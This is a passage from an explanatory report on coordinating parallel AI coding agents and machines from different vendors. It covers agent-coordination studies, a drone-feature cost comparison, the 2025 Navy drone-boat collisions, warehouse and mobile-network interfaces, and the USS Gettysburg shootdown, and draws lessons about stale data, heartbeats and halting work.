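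### What carries over to a single owner

Mediratta and colleagues treat giving both requests to one agent as an ideal, because nobody could collect every request before work starts in a project with thousands of developers. Someone running five agents has that option, because that person already knows all the requests and can give every agent the full list.

The 16 per cent figure therefore shows what can happen when nobody combines the requests, not a limit on what one owner's agents can achieve. A company can easily fail to combine them if two employees each start an agent on the same code without telling each other.

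The orchestrator condition most resembles a system with a single owner. One agent received both requests, had to give each to a separate sub-agent, and was not allowed to write code itself. It did slightly worse than one agent working alone, though the differences could be chance. Giving both requests to one agent recovered most of what the parallel agents had lost, but delegating them to sub-agents brought no further benefit and used 58 per cent more tokens on contradictory pairs. The orchestrator was free to run its sub-agents one after the other, so its results don't show that parallel work is safe.

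With the open-weight models, orchestrators did clearly worse than single agents, passing 46 per cent of contradictory pairs compared with 60 per cent. Their recorded token use was a third lower, which is odd for a method that needs three agents instead of one. The logs may not include all of the sub-agents' tokens.

### Scopes, claims and merge order

Four other projects test particular ways of coordinating. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives pairs of agents a message channel and tells them they are teammates. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) uses the NP-Bench benchmark to compare planning in advance with warnings during the work. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) has software reserve parts of files for each agent before the agent can edit them. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) tests grite, a system that combines leases on tasks with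 a shared record of finished tasks.

| Project | Sample | Main result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperBench | 652 two-agent tasks, five models | About 25% success for the leading models, half the rate of one agent; messages reduced merge conflicts but not failures | Models from 2025 |
| NP-Bench | Mainly one interface change, run 5 to 15 times on each of three models | No successes without a plan, 60–100% with one | Hand-written plans compared with deliberately vague warnings |
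| Claim Plane | 30 CooperBench pairs, 360 runs | Success rose from 23% to 50% | Almost every pair ended up running in sequence |
| grite | Simulated agents, up to 32 at once | Repeated work fell from 78% to 0% | No language models and no real code |

CooperBench helps explain why messages do so little. Its agents were fairly good at agreeing where each would edit, but worse at agreeing what to build. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29 per cent of runs had merge conflicts, against 52 per cent otherwise. But one pair that divided up the line numbers correctly never discussed which values their code should use, and failed. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 42 per cent of the failures to an agent that carried on as if its partner's clearly explained work didn't exist.

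In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 69 per cent with two agents to 47 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent adds a feature that must also work. If features succeed independently, the two-agent result implies that each one works about 83 per cent of the time. At that rate, three features would all work 57 per cent of the time, and four would all work 47 per cent of the time. The actual rates were well below these, so crowding probably did some harm as well.

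NP-Bench's planner works from a declared scope for each task, which lists the files the task will change and the interfaces it relies on.

1. Tasks whose scopes overlap do not run at the same time, or one of them gets a different file to work in.
2. If one task changes an interface that another relies on, the change to the interface merges first.
3. The agent that relies on it receives the new version in its instructions before it starts.

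In the main test, one agent changed an invoice field from "amount", in dollars, to "amountCents", in whole cents, while another wrote code to add up invoices. The two files merged cleanly, but the total was wrong unless the second agent knew about the change. With a plan, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in all 15 runs, GPT-5-Codex in all five, and the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 in three of five. With only a warning that a teammate might be editing something, all three models failed every time.

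Planning did better than detection in this test, but the plan came early and described the new field exactly, while the warning came during the work and described nothing. The test therefore can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of detail, as Muku acknowledges. Other evidence suggests that detail matters a lot. In the Django experiment, a precise description of the other agent's change was enough to rescue most runs. *CoAgent*'s notifications also came late, but they contained the new value, and agents could usually repair their work.

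Planning ahead is still better when someone can foresee the clash, since repairs take time and agents sometimes get them wrong. When nobody foresaw the clash, a precise notice is far better than none, even if it comes late.

A plan also depends on agents keeping to it. None of the five agents that Muku tested on a shared file strayed outside its scope, but with so few runs, the true rate of straying could be as high as 43 per cent.

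### Claims on files

Declaring a scope accurately is harder than obeying it. In Nikolaev's study, one language model predicted which parts of which files each task would need, and a cheaper one then wrote the code. Under the study's broad-claim policy, the software reserved everything an agent might need and ran agents with overlapping claims one after another. Under the narrow-claim policy, it reserved only what an agent was sure to need, and extended the claim later if the agent needed another part that was on its list of possible edits.

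| Policy | Pairs passed | Pairs run in sequence | Cost per pair | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, no claims | 23% | 0% | $0.028 | 134 s |
| Broad claims | 50% | 97% | $0.092 | 188 s |
| Narrow claims | 22% | 40% | $0.085 | 172 s |
| Always in sequence | 50% | 100% | $0.025 | 181 s |

Broad claims worked because they made agents take turns in nearly every run, including 42 of the 45 runs on pairs that CooperBench labels as free of conflict. Agents that took turns without claims passed just as many pairs at about a quarter of the cost.

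Narrow claims distinguished the two groups better, but the software stopped 46 of the 90 runs because an agent tried to edit something it had not declared. In 45 of those, the agent had declared the right file but the wrong part of it. An owner should therefore probably let agents claim whole files, or at least let them ask to expand their claims instead of stopping them.

Even with perfect claims, running the conflict-free half in parallel and the rest in sequence would have taken an average of roughly (134 + 181)/2, or 158 seconds, only about 13 per cent less than always working in sequence. These times are estimates, because the study sent its requests to the models one at a time.

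Claims on whole tasks have a different weakness, which is that an agent can repeat a task as soon as another agent has finished it and released the lease. In grite's simulations with 32 agents and no coordination, 78 per cent of completed work repeated something already finished. Leases on tasks reduced this only to 64 per cent. Adding the shared record of finished tasks eliminated repeats, and the group finished more than three times as many different tasks per round as with no coordination.

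The result of zero is almost guaranteed because Sarkar programmed the agents to skip anything listed in the record. Real agents could ignore the record, and grite cannot force them to respect its leases either.

### When one agent is better

All of these methods try to reduce the problems caused by dividing the work, but often it is better not to divide it. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared one agent with a main agent that could start sub-agents, on tasks that required writing a whole program or library. On randomly chosen tasks, the sub-agents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. When the same amount was spent on each setup, the single agent did as well or better.

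Sub-agents helped more on hard tasks, partly because of extra checking rather than teamwork. A single agent tended to stop as soon as its own checks passed, while sub-agents checked more. On 16 hard tasks, each with a working copy of the program to imitate, sub-agents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8.8 points and its cost by 275 per cent. One added sentence telling a single agent to start by studying the original program raised the score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50 per cent. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which checks its work for longer unprompted, sub-agents added only 2.8 points.

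The study also shows how dividing work can fail. In one run, a main agent rebuilding an interpreter for the Lua programming language wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a sub-agent. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent was responsible for providing it. This omission accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single-agent version passed.

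In another run, the main agent edited code that every input passed through, and the edit rejected any text followed by a line break. The agent then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs, and missed the fault. After merging, agents need to test with new inputs, because the old ones may not trigger the fault.

Sub-agents can make coding agents much less successful at small jobs. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, ran three commercial coding agents on 354 tasks, with and without sub-agents. On 100 short repairs to existing code, turning sub-agents on cut Claude Code's success rate from 83 to 59 per cent and Kimi Code's from 77 to 59, while Codex's stayed at 71.

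One of the longer runs failed because of bad timing. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program with many commands. After 17.5 minutes, it divided the commands among 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them to finish, assuming that each could take up to two hours. Two reported back before time ran out. The main agent had not yet combined or tested anything, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests. The main agent should have merged each part as it arrived and given the sub-agents a deadline well before its own.

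In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026), by contrast, a manager agent divided long tasks based on the dependencies between their parts. Each sub-agent worked on a separate copy of the code, and test results determined whether each merge was kept. This approach beat single agents on two benchmarks, and giving the single agent more steps did not reliably close the gap. Lyu and colleagues point out that one of those benchmarks lets agents run the same tests that determine their score. Such a dependable check on each merge may partly explain the result.

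Several agents can also save time when the parts of a task are nearly independent. On a benchmark that tests each module of a library separately, Lyu and colleagues' teams of agents finished in 19 minutes on average, compared with 27 for a single agent. The teams were no faster than a single agent on complete programs.

### A choice for three features

Suppose the farm's scheduling software has a function that takes a field and a start time and returns whether a drone may fly. The farmer wants three new features. One checks the wind and gives a reason for any refusal, one checks the battery and gives the longest safe flight, and one checks for people nearby and suggests a later time. All three need the function to return more than yes or no. Three agents working separately would probably change the return value in three different ways.

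One agent first settles the interface by changing the shared function to return whether the flight may go ahead, the reason, the maximum minutes and the next possible time. It adds tests for these and merges the change before the other agents start. Each feature then gets its own file, and only the first agent may change the shared function. The features merge one at a time, and the full set of tests runs after each merge.

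This cost comparison uses invented figures. Each feature takes 30 minutes and $10, settling the interface takes 10 minutes and $3, and merging and testing together take 10 minutes and $3. If the combined version fails, one agent repairs it in an hour for $20.

ParallACT's complementary pairs allow a rough estimate of the chances of success. Unaware agents passed 57 per cent of these pairs. Three features make three pairs, so if the pairs were independent, all three features would fit together in 0.57³, or 19 per cent, of cases. Agents working in sequence passed 77 per cent, and parallel agents that knew both requests passed 83 per cent. Assuming 80 per cent for both of the more careful plans gives 0.8³, or 51 per cent. This figure is a guess for the interface-first plan, which none of these studies tested with three agents.

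| Plan | Time and cost before repairs | Chance of working first time | Average time and cost with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run all three in parallel | 40 min, $33 | 19% | 89 min, $49 |
| Settle the interface, then run in parallel | 50 min, $36 | 51% | 79 min, $46 |
| Run in sequence | 100 min, $33 | 51% | 129 min, $43 |

Running everything in parallel costs the most and on average takes longer than settling the interface first, though it looks fastest at the start. Working in sequence is the cheapest and by far the slowest. If the farmer needs the features today, settling the interface first is worth the extra $3. If they can wait until tomorrow, working in sequence is fine, and one agent could do all three. In ParallACT, a single agent given both requests used 11 to 15 per cent fewer tokens than two agents working in sequence.

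The answer changes if the features are less related. With these figures, plain parallel work is the better of the two faster plans if its chance of working first time is above about 36 per cent, or 71 per cent for each pair of features. Three features in separate files that only read the function's existing output would probably be well above that threshold.

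## Joining systems from different vendors

The farm's three coding agents could share one interface because one agent wrote it and the others received it in their instructions. A buyer of finished products seldom has that option. Each supplier has already decided how its machines name places, measure height and respond to "stop", so the buyer has to find the differences before the machines operate together.

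### What the buyer has to settle

Suppose the farm replaces its spraying drone with one from another company. This table lists what the buyer has to settle, with an example of what could otherwise go wrong.

| What to settle | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Both companies number their drones from 1, so one order launches two aircraft |
| Units | An order to fly at 60 means 60 metres to one drone and 60 feet to the other |
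| Clocks | One drone's clock is 20 seconds slow, so it leaves a field 20 seconds after its reservation ends |
| Meanings of commands | "Stop" makes one drone hover and the other land |
| Order of authority | The scheduling agent launches a drone while the manufacturer's own service is recalling it |
| Lost link | A drone that loses contact flies home through the block of air where the other is waiting |

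A common message format can standardize names and units without determining which system gives way. Two drones can correctly transmit to each other that they are about to enter the same block of air, and still collide because neither has a rule for which one waits. Credentials don't help either, since both drones are authorized to fly.

A common interface saves work. To connect five suppliers' products directly to each other, engineers would have to build ten links, one for each pair, but with a common interface they need only five adapters, one per product.

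### The July 2025 boat collision

In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, an autonomous boat stopped unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit the stopped boat's starboard side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters reported that August, with videos of the incident, that rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats.

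The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a black boat that approaches at high speed, hits a wave, rides over the front of a drifting grey boat and then seems to continue on its course. The magazine identified the grey boat as Saronic's Corsair and the black one as BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC) from their appearance. Reuters matched the name GARC-096 and the boat's structure to known images. So it is fairly clear which boat hit which, although the Navy and both builders declined to comment.

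The cause is much less clear. One anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters that this accident and another in June both came from software failures combined with human error. These included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The public accounts leave several questions open:

- Why did the Saronic boat stall?
- Whose autonomy software was each boat running?
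- Did the BlackSea boat detect the other one, or receive its position?
- Could anyone have stopped it in time?

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had acquired technology for the tests. After the collision, it paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the vessels. Neither side gave a reason. L3Harris said it stood behind its product, and the pause alone doesn't show that its software was at fault.

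There is also no public evidence that the boats collided because they came from different companies. A fast boat that fails to avoid a stationary one could just as easily hit another of the same model. The builder's name doesn't establish whose software was steering, because the U.S. Navy has been developing both government and industry autonomy software for the GARC.

Katrina Manson describes the June accident in the book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026). Support vessels were towing GARCs out to sea with the drone boats' autonomy switched off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent one GARC a message that unlocked its autonomous mode. Its L3Harris software was set to keep 80 metres away from every other object, but the boat was still tied to the towboat. It sped off, swerved back and forth and capsized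 the towboat. The towboat's captain, who had no way of taking control of the drone, was thrown into the water and rescued by another crew.

The main problem there was the order of authority. One mistaken message from the dock could release the lock, but the person in most danger could not override the boat. The boats later got a physical button to block such commands and a prominent display of their current mode.

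A buyer also needs to decide who maintains the software that connects the products, because any supplier's update can break it. Aditi Kumar, a former deputy head of the Defense Innovation Unit, raised this in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), a discussion of the Pentagon programme behind the tests. Each armed service had led its own purchases, but much of the software was meant for all of them, and nobody had settled who would own and maintain it. Kumar said autonomy across different kinds of system was "not there yet". The Navy is nevertheless buying both boats in quantity. BlackSea had delivered more than 100 GARCs by August 2025, and MarineLink's *U.S. Navy Selects Saronic for Sea Testing of MUSV Marketplace Program* (2026) mentions a Corsair production contract worth over $400 million.

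### Warehouse robots

Warehouses have a more developed arrangement called VDA 5050. It is a common interface between mobile robots and the fleet control, a central program that gives them orders. The German associations for carmakers (VDA) and machine builders (VDMA) publish it. The current edition, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), fixes the units, the time format and a shared origin for all maps, and identifies each robot by manufacturer and serial number.

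An order describes a route as a series of points and the connections between them. Suppose two robots from different makers, A and B, are approaching the same crossing.

1. The fleet control sends A its route but releases only the part before the crossing.
2. A drives to the last released point and stops there unless it receives a further release.
3. Once B has cleared the crossing, the fleet control releases the next part of A's route in an update with a higher number.
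4. If an older update arrives late, A rejects it because its number is too low, much as a storage system rejects an old fencing token.

The fleet control can't change a part of the route it has already released, because the robot may already have driven it. It can send a cancellation, but that message may also get lost. A robot that loses its link carries on to the last released point and stops, so the fleet control has to keep that whole stretch clear. Longer releases therefore block more space. Releasing 30 metres at a time lets a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second drive for 20 seconds without an update, but other robots have to stay off the part it has not yet covered.

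The same interface also covers instructions that a robot can't follow. If an order specifies an exact path and the robot can't process paths, the robot must reject the order instead of choosing its own path.

According to VDA (2026), version 3.0 is the first to account for robots that plan their own routes. A robot must request permission before entering certain zones, even if its order already includes released points inside them, and it must treat no reply as a refusal. If the fleet control withdraws permission, it must assume the robot still has permission until the robot confirms the withdrawal. Permissions can also expire at a set time, so the robot's clock must agree with the fleet control's.

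The fleet control settles conflicts between robots, but VDA 5050 doesn't specify how it should choose routes, rank robots or resolve deadlocks. Two fleet controls could both follow the interface correctly and handle the same doorway differently. VDA 5050 also excludes safety requirements, cybersecurity, acceptance tests and the division of responsibility between the companies involved. Wagner, Toenning and colleagues write in *Teleoperating Mobile Robots via VDA 5050* that the interface has no built-in support for remote driving by a person, so engineers usually add it separately for each type of robot. Even the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which leads the technical development, says that robots still need onboarding.

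VDA 5050 assumes a single fleet control system for all the robots. Open-RMF, an open-source project that grew out of work for hospitals in Singapore, suits buyers whose suppliers each insist on keeping their own control system. An adapter for each fleet posts its robots' planned routes to a shared schedule. When two routes conflict, the adapters exchange proposals, and a separate program called a judge picks a combination of them. For example, if robot A could wait 10 seconds or robot B could take a 25-second detour, a judge that minimises total delay would make A wait.

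In Open-RMF, a judge settles conflicts using criteria chosen by the company that installs the system. Open-RMF can control each fleet only as far as its supplier allows. Some fleets accept new routes, some can only be paused, and some only report where their robots are. If two report-only fleets shared a corridor, Open-RMF couldn't make either give way, so its documentation allows at most one such fleet in any shared space.

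### Mobile networks

Programs that control a mobile network can interfere with each other through settings that look unrelated, which is harder to see than robots competing for floor space on a map. O-RAN, a set of specifications from an alliance of operators and suppliers, lets an operator combine network equipment and software from different companies. A central controller runs small programs called xApps, which can adjust base stations in under a second. One xApp might save energy while another spreads users across cells. The specifications distinguish three kinds of conflict.

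| Conflict | What the xApps do | When the controller can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Set the same parameter to different values | Before applying the change |
| Indirect | Set different parameters that affect the same behaviour | Beforehand, if engineers have recorded the connection |
| Implicit | Pursue different goals through different parameters, and one worsens the other's results | Usually only from test results or a drop in performance |

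In a simplified example of an indirect conflict, cell X is busy and its neighbour Y is quiet. Normally a phone changes cell only when the other signal is more than 3 decibels (dB) stronger, which stops it switching constantly. A load-balancing xApp gives Y a 5 dB bonus for phones leaving X. Phones then move to Y unless X is at least 2 dB stronger, and return only when X is more than 3 dB stronger, so no phone meets both conditions.

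A second xApp, which is meant to prevent dropped calls by switching phones earlier, cuts the margin to 1 dB. Phones now leave X unless it is at least 4 dB stronger than Y, and leave Y when X is more than 1 dB stronger. A phone that receives X 2 dB more strongly than Y meets both conditions, so it bounces between the cells. Neither change alone would cause this. With a bonus *b* and a margin *m*, phones bounce whenever *b* is greater than 2*m*, so a controller programmed with this rule could reject the second change.

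*Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) describes a simulation of a controller that detects conflicts between xApps and limits what the competing xApps can do. In the simulation, network performance improved significantly, but reliability fell slightly.

Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2023) took a bargaining approach in *Conflict Management in the Near-RT-RIC of Open RAN*. One of their methods picks the setting with the highest product of the xApps' scores. If one setting gives two xApps scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.5, the totals are equal, but the method picks the second because its product is 0.30 rather than 0.18. This avoids sacrificing either xApp's goal, which only makes sense if the operator cares about both. An emergency service, for example, may deserve absolute priority.

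An operator can also test xApps together before using them. Brach del Prever and colleagues (2024) did this in *PACIFISTA*, using a network emulator. They found that xApps with conflicting goals could reduce performance by up to 30 per cent. Even xApps with similar goals could reduce users' data speed by 16 per cent, a problem that a buyer would have missed by checking only that the goals were compatible.

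The O-RAN specifications make the operator's controller responsible for managing conflicts but largely leave the method to whoever builds it. The operator still has to decide how much energy saving justifies a slower connection.

### Agent protocols

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in 2025, is a common way for AI agents to describe their abilities, accept tasks and return results. As *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) points out, it doesn't determine what happens when two orchestrators assign conflicting changes to the same file, so there is no arbiter unless the buyer appoints one. *MPAC* also argues that A2A assumes a single orchestrator with authority over the other agents, but that is a narrow reading, since Google promoted A2A for agents from different companies.

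MPAC, their own protocol, adds this missing part. A program called the coordinator manages each session, roughly as follows:

1. Each agent announces what it plans to change, and how long the plan is valid.
2. The coordinator looks for overlaps and reports any conflict to the agents involved.
3. The agents accept or dispute the report and can explain their positions.
4. An owner or appointed arbiter decides. If someone escalates the dispute, the decision passes to a named person or agent.
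5. If nobody decides in time, the coordinator freezes the disputed files and rejects further changes to them.
6. The coordinator runs a version check on each finished change.

The session's rules determine who may be arbiter, so agents can't appoint themselves. In the stricter of two modes, agents need approval before changing anything. If the coordinator fails, agents may continue planning but must stop changing shared files. When the coordinator recovers, it checks for changes made while it was down and refers discrepancies for a decision instead of merging them automatically.

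In one demonstration, Alice's agent was to fix a security fault while Bob's was to tidy up code in two of the same files. When asked separately, both agents proposed that the security fix go first. The coordinator still had to reject the first attempt by Bob's agent because it was based on the old versions of the files.

Qian and colleagues treat Alice and Bob as separate principals, although the two work on the same team. Their employer owns both agents' work and can appoint an arbiter. Principals with no common employer, such as the US and Kuwaiti forces in the March 2026 shootdown, have to agree on an arbiter in advance.

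The evidence for MPAC's speed is weak. Three agents reviewed a set of code changes in 27 seconds with MPAC, and in 132 seconds when they worked one after another with a person passing messages between them. Each time comes from a single run. The agents spent 63 of the 132 seconds waiting for the language model, so removing every other delay would have made the work only about twice as fast. The rest of the almost fivefold gain came from working in parallel. A fairer test would have compared MPAC with three parallel agents using ordinary version checks.

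MPAC also leaves the method of finding conflicts to whoever builds the coordinator. A coordinator that compares only the files agents plan to change would miss the conflict in the Kubernetes canary case described earlier, where the damage came from what an agent had read.

### Do agents from different vendors conflict more?

The best available data comes from *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, which replayed real changes by coding agents and tried to merge pairs that had been open at the same time in the same project. Textual conflicts occurred in 48 of 115 pairs (41.7 per cent) from different coding products, and in 119 of 601 pairs (19.8 per cent) from the same product.

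Mixing vendors may not explain all of that large difference, because the two sets of pairs came from different mixes of projects and products. Some projects have many more conflicts than others, whoever writes the code. The researchers therefore compared one mixed pair and one same-product pair within each of 60 projects. The mixed pair conflicted in 26 projects and the same-product pair in 17.

In most projects, the mixed pair and the same-product pair had the same result. They differed in 21 projects: only the mixed pair conflicted in 15, and only the same-product pair in 6. If mixing made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.078). The rate at which each product's changes conflicted with each other also explains much of the original gap. Based on those rates, the researchers would have expected 37.4 per cent of the mixed pairs to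 conflict, fairly close to the actual 41.7 per cent.

The data doesn't establish a vendor effect, and the researchers don't claim one, but 60 projects are too few to rule out a modest effect. "Different products" is also a loose category, since two coding tools can run on the same language model. The replay counted only textual conflicts, not changes that merged cleanly but then failed.

In 79 of the 167 conflicts, the two agents had edited none of the same files. They had started from different versions of the project, so merging their copies also brought in other people's edits. The researchers could rebuild 48 of these pairs from a common version, and all 48 then merged cleanly. Agents need a common starting version for much the same reason that warehouse robots need a common map origin.

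Trying a merge took a median of 0.02 seconds, so a team could test all 190 pairs among 20 agents in about four seconds. At that speed, the team has little reason to guess which vendors' agents are likely to conflict.

### Mixed or identical systems

Buying everything from one vendor avoids many mismatches, but one fault can then affect every machine. Suppose two drones on a collision course will collide only if both fail to react, and each fails in 1 per cent of encounters. They collide in one encounter in 100 if they run the same software and always fail in the same situations, but in only one in 10,000 if their failures are completely independent.

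Products from different vendors usually fall somewhere in between. They may use the same language model, satellite signals or map. If a tenth of each drone's failures come from a shared cause, both fail in about

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108

of encounters, or one in 925. That is about nine times better than identical drones, far short of the hundredfold gain from full independence. Separate development doesn't guarantee independence either. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately from the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

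Mixing vendors can also cause new accidents, for example if the drones interpret a command differently. With these figures, the mixed pair is safer only if such mismatches cause a collision in fewer than about one encounter in 112. Without integration work, the rate could easily be higher.

Whether to use one vendor or several also depends on what the machines do for each other. Drones that each make half of an avoiding turn need to follow the same rule, so it makes sense to run one vendor's software on all of them. A monitor that stops those drones when they come too close is more useful if it comes from another vendor and uses different sensors, because it is then less likely to miss an obstacle that the drones miss.

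## Keeping a shared picture and stopping in time

A monitor can prevent a collision only if it has the drones' current positions and can get a stop command to them in time. In the Red Sea on the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg lost track of its own side's aircraft. It shot down one US Navy jet and narrowly missed another. An officer who could have told the ship to stop gave no order for almost five minutes.

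### The Gettysburg shootdown

The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the Harry S. Truman carrier group, which Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking with drones and missiles. The Navy published its investigation in December 2025, with many passages blacked out. Air Force Times gives the fullest timeline.

The confusion began with the planning of that day's strikes on Yemen. The Gettysburg took no part in it, and the air-defence briefing did not reach every unit. The strikes began at about 5 p.m. Link 16, the radio network on which ships and aircraft share positions and identities, was down from about 6 until just after 9. The Houthis hit back sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who raised it with his superiors.

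TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) describe several more problems as the jets came back to land. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage. The radar plane overhead also had radar trouble. In the room where the crew track aircraft and control weapons, one watch was handing over to the next. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new watch did not know the ship's IFF equipment had malfunctioned.

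People on the Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft had already landed. When two jets appeared on their screens, the crew marked them as unknown, then took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Such missiles were a real threat, as the group had shot down two of them and two attack drones around that time, according to a US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

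At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the cruiser fired at an F/A-18 that had been refuelling other jets. Its two crew members saw the missile turn towards them, ejected just before it hit, and survived. About a minute later, a second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind another F/A-18. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

A lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly markings on what the crew had called a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who oversees the fight on the admiral's behalf, could have ordered the cruiser to hold fire. The second missile followed the first so closely that only an almost immediate order could have prevented it. For the rest of the five minutes, the danger was mainly to the third jet and anyone else still in the air.

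| Type of cause | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Technical | The IFF display showed old data, left out Mode 5 replies and failed to match replies with the shared radar picture. Link 16 had been dropping out for weeks. |
| Training | A 10-day joint exercise at sea shrank to two days because of a shortage of fuel ships. The cruiser spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group. |
| Command | Planners left the cruiser out. Crews did not properly report equipment faults to their superiors. Nobody ordered a halt. |

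The accounts differ on how much the equipment mattered. The Navy's public summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites only insufficient joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article lists the IFF malfunction. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting the ships' Aegis air-defence system, and it found the IFF fault across the fleet. So technical faults did contribute, but they did the most damage where people did not know about them. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. They blamed the captain most, because other information available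 to him showed that the jets were friendly.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three similar cruisers, describes two warnings that had no effect. His account, Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, predates the published investigation and relies partly on unnamed informants. An operator on the Gettysburg apparently recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the message got stuck in the ship's computer. Someone on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but did not insist. Eyer also explains that the ship's missile system queries a target by IFF before every shot and will not fire if it gets a valid reply, which can't protect a friendly jet if the reply never gets through.

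### How old is the information?

A position report describes where a craft was when the report was made. If a craft moves at 200 metres per second and its last report is 10 seconds old, it may be 200 × 10 = 2,000 metres from the reported position. Without knowing the craft's direction, the receiver can only assume that it is somewhere within 2 kilometres of that position.

If the report includes speed and direction, the receiver can estimate the craft's current position by assuming that neither has changed. The remaining error comes from any change in speed or direction since the report. A jet that began turning at 10 metres per second squared, roughly the acceleration of gravity, would be about ½ × 10 × 10² = 500 metres from the estimate after 10 seconds.

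All of this requires a timestamp of when the sensor took the measurement. The arrival time is no substitute, because a report that spent eight seconds in a queue would look new. The clocks also have to agree, because at this speed a sensor clock that is two seconds wrong adds up to 400 metres of error.

The designer can then set an expiry age by dividing the error the task can tolerate by the craft's top speed. A farm drone that flies at 10 metres per second and must be located to within 20 metres needs a report every two seconds. The screen should fade older positions or label them with their age, so that nobody mistakes them for current ones.

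For a software agent, the expiry age depends on how often the data changes. Suppose other agents edit the farm's flight plan at random times, once every 20 minutes on average. A five-minute-old copy has a 22 per cent chance of being out of date, and a 30-second-old copy has about a 2.5 per cent chance. The software around the agent can record when the agent read each item and make it reread the plan before doing anything it can't undo.

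### Matching tracks from different sensors

Different sensors rarely report the same object at exactly the same position. A track is a series of reports that a system attributes to one object. A shared picture depends on working out which tracks from different sensors represent the same object.

Suppose a radar typically misplaces a jet by 300 metres and the jet's own report over the data link is typically wrong by 400 metres. If the errors are independent, the two positions will typically differ by √(300² + 400²) = 500 metres. A designer might treat two positions as the same aircraft if they are within three times that distance, or 1,500 metres.

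Now suppose the data-link report is 10 seconds old and nobody has corrected for the jet's movement. The positions are up to 2 kilometres further apart, so the match fails. The screen shows a friendly aircraft where the jet was and an unknown object where it is now. Raising the limit to 3 kilometres would restore the match, but it could also attach the friendly label to a missile flying nearby. A better solution is to bring both positions forward to the same moment before comparing them.

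Interruptions in tracking cause a similar problem. According to Eyer, at least one operator on the Gettysburg had received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing. When the radar picked the jet up again, the crew labelled it a missile. After a two-minute gap, a jet flying at 200 metres per second could be anywhere within 24 kilometres of its last known position, so software can't just give the old label to the next object detected. It can still warn the crew that a friendly jet is unaccounted for in that area, which is a good reason to check again before firing.

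### Heartbeats and failed safeguards

A heartbeat is a short message that a system sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. If the messages stop, either the system or the link has failed, but the receiver cannot determine which.

The designer has to decide how many missed heartbeats should set off an alarm. Suppose a drone sends one every second and the radio loses 5 per cent of them at random. Sounding the alarm after one miss would cause about three false alarms a minute, and people would soon ignore it. Waiting for three misses in a row would cut that to about one every two hours and 20 minutes, but the alarm would sound two seconds later. In practice losses often come in bursts, so the designer should measure them before choosing a number.

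A heartbeat proves only that the part sending it works. An IFF set could send perfect heartbeats while its display showed old replies. A better test checks the whole chain. The ship's crew can interrogate an aircraft already known to be friendly and confirm that the right symbol appears on the operator's screen. Similarly, if a drone is supposed to reject updates in flight, the farm can send it a harmless dummy update in the air and raise an alarm if the drone accepts it.

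An alarm about a broken safeguard should also change what the system may infer. A missing reply is weak evidence of a threat even when the IFF set works, and it is no evidence when the set is broken, because then every aircraft seems silent. The software should then stop counting a missing reply against an aircraft, alert everyone authorized to fire, and request other proof. An incoming watch should have to confirm that it has read the list of failed safeguards before it takes over.

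### Calling a halt

Anyone who sees a danger should be able to stop work, but only a few named people should be able to restart it. A needless pause usually wastes a little time, while a restart can bring the danger back.

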